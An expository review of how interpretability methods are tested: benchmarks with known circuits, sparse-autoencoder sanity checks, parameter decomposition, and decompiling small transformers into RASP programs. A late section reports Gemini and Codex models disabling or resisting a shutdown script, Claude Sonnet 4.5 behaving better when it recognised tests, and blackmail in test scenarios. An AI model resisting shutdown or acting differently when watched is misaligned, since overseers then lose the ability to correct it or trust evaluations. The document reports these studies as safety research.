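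The InterpBench ranking may have its own bias, because the networks' very small gradients put some methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a score stays at 6 until an activation passes 1, then falls by 2 for each further unit. A swap that raises the activation from 0 to 4 lowers the score by 6. Attribution patching estimates no effect, because the gradient at 0 is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients at several points along the way. The average at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 is −1.5, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct −6. This may be why the integrated-gradients variant kept up with ACDC when plain attribution patching did not.

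### Comparing the rankings with ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues' worst-case argument is that methods that fail on InterpBench are likely to fail on large language models, but methods that pass it may not succeed on those models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to check both claims. Its Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores the same methods on four ordinary language models and on a network trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit.

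The circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so the benchmark measures how closely each proposed circuit matches the full model's behaviour. It scores the model with everything ablated as 0 and the full model as 1. If the margin between two answers is −4 for the ablated model and 4 for the full model, a circuit with a margin of 2 scores (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75, which is 0.25 away from the full model. The benchmark averages this distance over circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for about 90% of the average, so the score depends little on circuits small enough to read.

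The table gives results for indirect object identification. For the known circuit, higher is better. For the ordinary models, lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (area under ROC curve) | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Llama-3.1 8B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
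| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Success on the known circuit didn't guarantee success elsewhere. Information flow routes, a method that doesn't intervene on the network, keeps an edge between two components when the first one's output closely resembles the second one's input. It did as well as one of the integrated-gradient methods on the known circuit, but worse than random on Llama.

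The claim about failure was less well supported. Exact patching, which measures the effect of every edge separately, did worse than random on the known circuit but had the best score on GPT-2 small. It also did poorly on Qwen, which suggests that the failure was still a useful warning. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The second problem would affect any network, so a failure it causes should count against the method more than a failure caused by unusually small gradients. Plain attribution patching, which did badly on InterpBench, came close to the best scores on GPT-2 small and Llama.

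This comparison is limited because it includes only one built network and uses a different measure for the ordinary models.

The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find the variables of a proposed algorithm inside a network. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. When researchers intervened on the answer variable in Gemma-2 2B for easy science questions, they got the predicted result 70% of the time with autoencoder features and 82% with neurons, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search, which is trained to find the variable in the network's activations, reached 88%.

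The benchmark's algorithms are hypotheses, not known mechanisms. For addition, methods must find a variable for carrying a one in Llama-3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues found evidence that this model doesn't need its apparent carry feature, so a method could score lower for failing to find a variable the model doesn't use.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the search for circuits. Nonlinear translations substantially improved the search for variables, but those gains are harder to interpret because flexible translations can also align an algorithm with a network that doesn't use it.

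### Training a method on answer keys

A collection of known circuits can also serve as training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph. It learns to use the activations and gradients around an edge to predict whether that edge belongs to the circuit. The researchers trained it on 25 built networks and tested it on 16 others.

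When the researchers combined the separate inputs of each attention head, 48 of InterpBench's 86 networks had the same circuits as eight others, so the benchmark contains far fewer distinct tests than networks. The researchers removed these duplicates and kept related programs on the same side of the train-test split to prevent the predictor from seeing the test circuits during training.

On the 16 test networks, the predictor's median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. Preventing the predictor from passing information between edges lowered the median to 0.926. Some test networks were much larger than any in training (up to 1,520 edges, compared with 262), so the predictor had learned more than the layout of small networks. But all the networks were built with the same method, so the predictor may have learned traits that ordinary networks lack.

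The researchers also reran Gupta and colleagues' five methods. The next table gives the median area when they used every available cut-off. The last two columns give median precision and recall when the circuit a method returned could have no more edges than the true one. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that were kept.

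| Method | Area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients again ranked highest, so that part of the original ranking looks fairly robust. But plain attribution patching moved from last place to well ahead of both probing methods. The order also depends on how researchers draw the curve. When the curve used circuits at ten fixed sizes instead of at every cut-off, the integrated-gradients version came first.

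The precision and recall figures are less encouraging than the areas. Even when the circuit a method found was allowed to be as large as the true one, it typically missed about 40% or more of the true edges. The true circuits contained a median of only 5.7% of a network's edges, so a high area is easy to misread, as in the example with 110 edges.

The same tests show that matching behaviour is an unreliable measure of whether a method has found the right edges. The graph predictor identified true edges better than node-level probing (average precision 0.49 versus 0.35), but its circuits matched the networks' behaviour less well (average distance 0.18 versus 0.14). A benchmark on ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, could have wrongly ranked node-level probing higher.

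### Two programs with the same answers

A method can find the right edges without showing what computation they carry out. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that check whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". One program makes the check directly, and the other breaks it into separate steps. The programs give the same answers at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which program is running.

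For four intermediate steps in these programs, the compiler identifies two directions in the residual stream that carry the result. Lžičař ablated them, recorded how the output scores changed, and tested how well each candidate pair of directions explained the changes. The test used three quarters of the sequences to fit how strongly each direction contributed and measured the error on the rest.

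The compiler's pair had essentially no error. Every incorrect pair with a known label had an error of at least 0.67, where 0 is a perfect fit. Random directions were harder to rule out because the best of 500 random pairs had an error between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the step. A wrong explanation can therefore fit closely if someone tries enough random pairs.

The test also stopped working under some conditions. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the right one. When the two directions were allowed to mix, instead of each being scaled separately, the test no longer distinguished the right pair from the random ones in three of the four intermediate steps. The changes that the candidates had to explain also came from ablating the correct directions, which nobody knows in an ordinary network. The experiment shows that interventions can distinguish between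 explanations when behaviour can't, but it doesn't show how to find the right one.

### Splitting weights into known parts

Edges and heads may be the wrong units in the first place, so some methods try to split the weights themselves into mechanisms. Consider a network that doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights are

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3],

where a semicolon separates the rows. When the second input is zero, the network needs only the first part. Splitting the weights into two equal halves would give the same sum, but the network would then need both halves on every input. A good split adds up to the original weights, uses few parts on each input, and keeps each part simple.

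*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method based on these rules, and tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. The method found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. One of these settings was how many parts should be active on each input, which researchers had to choose in advance and would not usually know for an ordinary network.

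*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced that setting with a learned importance between 0 and 1 for every part on every input. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount and the output must still stay the same. A penalty on high importance pushes the method to find parts that most inputs don't need.

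Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms in all five toy models, including three from the earlier work and two harder ones that attribution-based decomposition had great difficulty decomposing correctly. This is good evidence that the new method is better, but the tests left out the necessary step of grouping the pieces it produces into mechanisms. The method splits each weight matrix separately into very simple pieces, so a mechanism that spans several layers comes out as several pieces. The researchers already knew which pieces belonged together in the toy models, but in an ordinary network they would need another method to group them.

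Bhagat and colleagues later traced the low error of one of the five models, the compressed-computation network, to a side effect of its design. This casts doubt on whether the network works as its designers intended, so recovering the parts they had in mind is weaker evidence that a method works than it first seemed.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied a later version to language models. These methods assume that a model's mechanisms add up to its weights, but tests on toy networks can't show whether that is true of transformers like these.

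### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without building a whole network. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and check whether the autoencoder finds the original directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. They gave the sparse autoencoders the correct number of features and average number active. All features were equally common in one version of the test, while in the other some were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in language models.

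| Autoencoder | Recovered when equally common | Recovered when frequency varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK always keeps the same number of features per example, while the other three allow the number to vary. All four reconstructed the activations reasonably well. In the test with varying frequencies, each explained about 71% of the variance but found almost only the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

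TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equally common features were recoverable from the data, so the other three autoencoders did not fail because the test was impossible. In the version with varying frequencies, even TopK missed more than half of the features, so the rare ones may have been too hard for any method to find.

Results also depend on how many features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic tests that autoencoders generally can't recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a modified training algorithm found nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each example contained only three features. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how sparse a language model's features are.

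*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. The data has 16,384 features, including related features that tend to occur together and specific features that occur only with a general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because they expect language models to contain more features than an autoencoder can represent.

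They then used each autoencoder feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect those features, but the autoencoders did not use all of it.

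Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that an autoencoder that fails on their artificial data is unlikely to work on a language model, because the data satisfies the method's assumption that every feature is a direction. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one for InterpBench, because the artificial data reproduced several known patterns from language models. For example, autoencoders with better reconstruction often had worse features. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to relate them, and those guesses may affect how the autoencoders rank. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, came first on this data but did no better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Korznikov and colleagues' data, where the features are unrelated.

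On real language models, the usual scores may not reveal such failures. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. These did about as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 versus 0.72).

The comparison is slightly less damaging than it looks, because the restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal. One of the most successful versions only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. But if the usual scores barely separate these autoencoders from fully trained ones, those scores can't establish that either kind has found the features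 the model uses.

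## Checking an explanation by rebuilding the mechanism

Researchers don't know the true mechanism inside an ordinary trained network, but they can still test an explanation of it. If the explanation is complete, they should be able to use it to build a network or program that behaves like the original.

Rebuilding a mechanism can expose gaps that a written explanation hides. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) warns that words such as "encode" and "process" can stand in for a step that nobody understands. Someone rebuilding the mechanism has to replace those words with weights or code.

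### Curve detectors written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this method to test their explanation of part of InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. They studied ten curve detectors, neurons that each respond most strongly to curves in a different orientation. In their explanation, early neurons detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. Each curve detector has positive weights from the neurons that detect lines running along its curve.

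A simplified arch detector might check three places. It adds 1 for a rising line on the left, 1 for a flat line in the middle and 1 for a falling line on the right, and it subtracts 1 for a line at any other angle. An arch scores 3. A long flat line scores 1 in the middle and −1 on each side, for a total of −1, so the detector stays off. Rotating the pattern gives a detector for an arch on its side. The real network contains many rotated copies, so a short explanation can cover a circuit with about 50,000 parameters.

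Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network from this explanation, without copying the original's weights. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he described the result as a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. He offered it as one way for researchers to check that they aren't fooling themselves.

The researchers then showed artificial curves to both networks. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, points out that such curves are easy to generate, so researchers can vary one property at a time. The hand-built neurons responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they did not handle different colours and textures as the natural ones do. The explanation therefore covers how the network recognises the shape of a curve but leaves out part of how it does so in photographs,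 a gap that varying only radius and orientation would not have revealed.

A rebuilt circuit can also repeat a mistake about which units to rebuild. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. A perfect copy of the ten neurons would still leave these out. However, Hu and colleagues point out that autoencoder features are not the only way to divide a network's activity, so the extra detectors may not be the network's own units either.

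### Translating a transformer into a program

Writing weights by hand is slow, and the researcher needs an explanation before starting. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automates the process for small transformers. Its method is the reverse of Tracr's, converting a trained transformer's weights into a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that lets attention heads weight tokens unequally.

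The method begins by rewriting the whole network as a program. At the start of the network, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying what it reads at one by what it reads at the other, so the score expands like an ordinary product of sums:

(a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.

The translation splits the head's attention score into four comparisons: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each comparison gets its own line in the program. The translation also separates what the head copies into information about tokens and information about positions. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Its comparisons refer to tokens and positions instead of unlabelled channels, so a reader can look up, for example, how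 strongly the head attends to "a" when the current token is "b".

Layer normalization interferes with this expansion because it divides the stream by its spread, which depends on everything in the stream. Suppose two paths through the network add 6 and 2 to a channel, and the spread is 4. After division they contribute 1.5 and 0.5. If a change in the second path doubles the spread to 8, the first path's contribution falls to 0.75, even though that path hasn't changed. The two paths can't have separate lines in the program unless the spread stays the same.

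Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the spread with a constant has a negligible effect on the network's output. They call this the linear layer-norm assumption and prove that, if it holds exactly, the program gives the same output as the network. In practice it holds only approximately, so they train the constants to keep the two outputs close and then measure how closely the outputs match.

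### From 16 million lines to three

An exact translation can still be far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable can skip the attention layer or pass through any of the four heads, which makes five routes. It can then skip the MLP layer or pass through it, which doubles the number to ten. The program starts with two variables, so it has 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Most of the lines come from attention, because each head compares every pair of variables. In the fourth layer, each head needs 4 million lines to compare 2,000 variables with each other, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

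Huang and colleagues simplify the program in three ways.

- They remove connections that make little difference to the output. A trainable gate controls each connection, and training balances the number of open gates against the change in the network's predictions. A learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they remove connections between whole components before looking at individual paths.
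- They try to split each MLP layer into operations that each take a single variable as input.
- They try to replace the remaining operations with simple ones from a library, such as "find the same token" or "find the position one earlier".

The translation succeeds if the program makes the same predictions as the original network on at least 90% of inputs. This is stricter than 90% agreement on single tokens, because one different token makes the whole input count as a mismatch. Among the successful programs, the average agreement was 95%.

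The 16-million-line program came from a network trained to output the most frequent character in a text. It shrank to three lines, which average the tokens, use the average as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. For the text "a b a c a", the scores are 0.6 for "a" and 0.2 each for "b" and "c", so the answer is "a". The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to an equivalent program.

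Library operations replaced only 34% of the lines that choose where to read from and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest kept their learned numbers, which the researchers had to interpret by inspection. In a network that sorts numbers, for instance, the attention scores are highest for the smallest number larger than the current one. The network therefore finds each next number directly, whereas Tracr's sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one.

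### How the copying program works

For one task, library operations were enough for the entire program. The network reads a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, then a separator, and has to write the list out again. It has two layers with one attention head each.

The head in the first layer reads the token one position back and stores it. The table shows what the head has stored by the time the network has copied 14 and 23.

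| Position | Token | Stored previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none |
| 2 | 14 | start marker |
| 3 | 23 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | separator | 9 |
| 7 | 14 | separator |
| 8 | 23 | 14 |

The current token is now 23, at position 8. The head in the second layer attends to position 4, where the *stored* token is 23, and copies the token there, which is 6. The network outputs 6 and repeats the process. Special rules produce the first number after the separator. When the list runs out, no number follows the current token, so a fixed bias toward the end marker determines the output.

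The program also shows why the numbers in a list must all be different. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, both 23 and 9 follow a 14, so the second head would average the two and could not select the correct one. In a harder version of the task, where tokens could repeat freely, none of the networks learned to copy lists much longer than those in training, and the translation failed.

Language models contain similar pairs of attention heads, known as induction heads. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but suggest that such models might contain short programs for particular tasks. They leave testing this to future work.

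### Which networks have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Theorists had conjectured that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. If networks that generalise this way run short programs, the translation should work on them.

There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that obey a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For each language, the network had to mark which symbols could come next. The table uses the network that generalised best on each task.

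| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of those, translated | Did not generalise | Of those, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic results fit the conjecture perfectly, and the formal-language results fit it fairly well. In the five languages where a network generalised but the translation failed, replacing the spread with a constant changed the network's answers too much. These networks may run short programs that the method can't express, or they may work in some other way.

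The link between generalising and having a translation was less consistent when training was repeated. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. In a copying task where single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, all ten networks generalised, but only seven had translations. In a task that mixed three sequences together, two networks had translations, although none of the ten generalised.

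In the repeated runs, the ten networks that named the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten translated to the same program, because a program doesn't record which head performs each operation. On other tasks, networks with the same training data and architecture translated to different programs. In the copying task, for example, there were four different programs among the seven networks that had translations.

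Some networks may not run a short program. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones. Huang and colleagues tried again to translate these six, requiring the programs to match the networks only on the shorter inputs. This worked for three of them, but the other three gave the right answers by a method the researchers could not reduce to a short program.

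### Programs from recurrent networks

An earlier method, MIPS, turns recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest recurrent network that could learn each task perfectly, then looked for whole numbers or true/false values in its hidden states.

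For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5. Each is 0.2 plus 1.5 times an integer, so the network may be storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state has an integer label, MIPS lists how the labels change at each step and searches for the simplest formula that fits.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS mapped them to the four combinations of two binary digits, one for the digit to write and one for the carry. At each position, the resulting program takes the two input digits and the previous carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. The table shows how it adds 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), starting with the lowest digits.

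| Step | Input digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from the last digit to the first, is 100, which is 4 in binary. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that this program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only where the two give the same output.

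MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Many of MIPS's failures occurred because noise put a few hidden states in the wrong place, or because the network used continuous quantities that don't correspond to whole numbers.

How readable a MIPS program is depends on how the method describes the hidden state. Doubling a hidden number and halving the weights applied to it doesn't change the network's answers, and there are endless changes like this. MIPS uses them to simplify the network before extracting a program. For a network that adds its last five inputs, the extracted program stores five numbers and adds them up. Without this step, the program starts with values such as 198 and 483 and contains updates such as a = −b + c + 190. It still gives the right answers,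 but few people would recognise that it adds five numbers.

### Programs written without looking at a network

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) produce similar programs without using a trained network. Their programs are written in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. For instance, a program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts a string if the totals are equal at the end and the closing brackets never outnumbered the opening ones. It rejects "][", which has equal totals, because the closing bracket comes first.

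To find a program, Jiang and colleagues start with an arbitrary one and change one rule at a time. Each program gets a penalty, mostly for misclassified examples but also for its size. The search always accepts a change that lowers the penalty or leaves it the same. It accepts a change that raises the penalty by Δ with probability

*e*^(−Δ/*T*),

where *T* generally falls as the search continues. Early on, the search can therefore pass through worse programs to reach better ones. With 1,000 examples for each of 18 languages, it found programs that classified every test string correctly for 14.

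Jiang and colleagues can also check a program against a reference program for every possible string. They translate both into the programming language Lustre, and an automatic checker looks for a string on which the two programs give different results. If it finds one, the search adds that string to its examples and continues. For 15 of the 18 languages, this produced a program that provably accepts the same strings as the reference.

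This work is a useful control for methods that start with a network. Jiang and colleagues found a verified program for one of the languages, the set of all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. Huang and colleagues' transformer for the same language was right on every test input, but they could not translate it into a program. A short program can therefore do what the transformer does, but this isn't evidence that the transformer runs that program or a similar one.

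### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Craver distinguishes *how-possibly* models, which describe a mechanism that could produce a behaviour, from *how-actually* models, which describe the mechanism that does produce it. *How-plausibly* models fall between the two and fit what researchers already know about the parts. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. For a model to explain a system, its parts must correspond to parts of that system.

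Accurate predictions don't show whether a model explains a system or only describes it. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict many electrical properties of nerve cells, but they insisted that the equations did not explain the nerve impulse, because they knew too little about what produced it. Craver argues that the model became an explanation only as later researchers discovered the details of the mechanism. An explanation is more useful in practice because it also predicts what will happen when someone changes the system.

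The copying task shows why the distinction matters for networks. A different program could count the current token's distance from the separator and copy the number at the matching position in the original list. It would give the same answer as the extracted program on every list without repeated numbers. Both programs are sufficient for the behaviour, so matching outputs can't show which one the network uses.

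By this standard, Jiang and colleagues' programs are how-possibly explanations of any transformer that does the same task. The hand-built curve detectors are closer to how-actually explanations, because the researchers derived their design from the connections in InceptionV1. Huang and colleagues' programs are closer still, because each one starts as a rewriting of the network's own weights. In the copying network, the weights are evidence for the stored-token account over counting.

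The simplified program could still misrepresent how the network works. Huang and colleagues train the gates, replacement constants and normalization constants to preserve the network's answers, and judge the program mainly by how well it reproduces those answers. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that similar pruning methods can do well on image tasks even when the network's weights are random.

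Huang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the pruning run by comparing all the runs that matched the network on more than 90% of inputs. For 10 of 21 networks, all of these runs produced the same program. For 17, they all produced a circuit that either contained the published one or was contained in it. This makes it less likely that the programs are accidents of a particular run, but a consistent bias in the pruning method would affect every run the same way.

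### Returning to the original network

To test whether a program is a how-actually explanation, researchers have to intervene on the original, unpruned network. An interchange intervention could distinguish the two copying programs. In the example list, the first head stores 23 at position 4 and stores 6 at position 5. A researcher could swap these two activations and let the network continue from the current token, 23.

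| Program | Where it reads from | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the stored previous token | Position 5, which now stores 23 | 9 |
| Counts from the separator | Position 4, as before | 6 |

If the original network writes 9, this is strong evidence that it uses the stored tokens as the extracted program does. If it still writes 6, the program is wrong or the network has another way to copy.

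If the network still copies correctly after a researcher ablates both steps of the program, something outside the program can also do the task. The opposite test, as in causal scrubbing, replaces the constants set during pruning with the discarded parts' activations from other inputs. The researcher then checks that the answers stay the same. Compact proofs could extend this check to every input, at least for small networks.

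If a program didn't come from the network, nobody knows where in the network its variables would be. Researchers would first have to search the activations for them, as Méloux and colleagues did for exclusive-or, and then test any match with ablations and new inputs.

Researchers could replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the hand-built ones and measure how well the network still recognises objects. This resembles the hybrid runs that Gao and colleagues used to train their bridges between sparse and dense models. Swapping the neurons would be a harder test than showing them artificial curves, because the later layers would have to work with the new neurons' output on real photographs, including those where colour and texture matter.

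Olah's talk describes an intervention on the original network, though in a different circuit. When the researchers removed a detector for animal heads and necks facing right, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a stricter standard that some researchers have proposed, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal path from input to output. The copying program is a proposed path of this kind for a two-layer network. The hand-built curve detectors cover only the first part of such a path, since they end well before InceptionV1 classifies the image.

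## Choosing a route for a given purpose

Huang and colleagues could reduce a network to three lines of code because the network was small and did one task. For a larger network or a different question, it may be better to accept a partial explanation or to build a network with known mechanisms. The choice depends on whether the aim is to explain an existing model, compare tools, learn what networks can compute, or produce a system that people understand before they use it.

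### Explaining a model already in use

Anyone who wants to know why a deployed model misbehaved has to study that model, because a network built to do the same task may do it differently. But a useful explanation doesn't always require looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, describes a case in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it finished them. In this setting, models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown.

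The team read Gemini's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

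A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the cause of its behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

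If the direction also contains concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the blackmail instead of uncovering it. DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to commit blackmail, so the outcome depends on which direction researchers choose.

Other tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

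The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model can invent thoughts. A description is therefore a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence on its own.

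The best evidence for an explanation of a deployed model is a correct prediction about its behaviour. DeepMind's team gives more weight to a finding that adding a direction to the model's activations increases blackmail than to a claim that some feature is "causally meaningful". Reverse engineering is the wrong choice if reading the model's reasoning would give the same answer sooner. It is also wrong for someone who needs a guarantee that a language model will never do something, because a partial explanation can't rule out causes in the part it omits.

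### Comparing interpretability tools

Researchers who want to compare tools should start with built networks, where they know the right answer. They should then check that the best tool there is also useful on ordinary models, since rankings can change, as they did for information flow routes.

DeepMind's team learned from its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders how much the choice of test matters. It compared designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and it says that in the first six months it learned little about whether autoencoders describe a model's activations in an interpretable way.

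Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't been looking for, including features that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a person or thing. A tool that is poor at detecting a known concept can therefore still be good at discovering unknown ones, so the test should match the intended use.

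A planted behaviour can provide a test even when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. DeepMind's team considers this a good test of understanding but notes that some successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the researchers could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents.

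Comparing each tool with a plain text search would expose this problem. Withholding the training data is a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, without that data, AI agents using their text descriptions could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the agents might have relied on traces of narrow fine-tuning. If a tool loses its advantage once researchers remove those traces, the original test was a poor way to choose it.

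### Finding out how a computation can be done

Researchers can show that a transformer can do something by building one that does it. Ganesan's network, for example, adds ten-digit numbers with only five parameters. Studying trained adders might not have revealed that so few are enough, because training tends to find larger solutions.

Such a demonstration should include a proof or a test on every input where possible, and should count everything the network uses, including constants in the code. Designers can also misunderstand a network they built, as happened with the compressed-computation model. They can catch such mistakes by removing the suspected cause of an ability and checking whether the ability disappears.

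Researchers need an algorithm in mind before they can build a network around it, and trained networks sometimes contain algorithms that they hadn't considered for the task. Nanda and colleagues learned how their network adds by rotation only after training it and looking inside. When nobody has an algorithm to test, a weight-sparse model is a reasonable compromise. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that using such models involves few assumptions about what researchers will find.

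### Systems whose workings must be known before use

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models for decisions such as those about bail, parole and health, instead of relying on explanations of unreadable ones. The readable models she has in mind usually have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules.

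Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of explaining a model with a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. Even if they always agreed, they might use different information.

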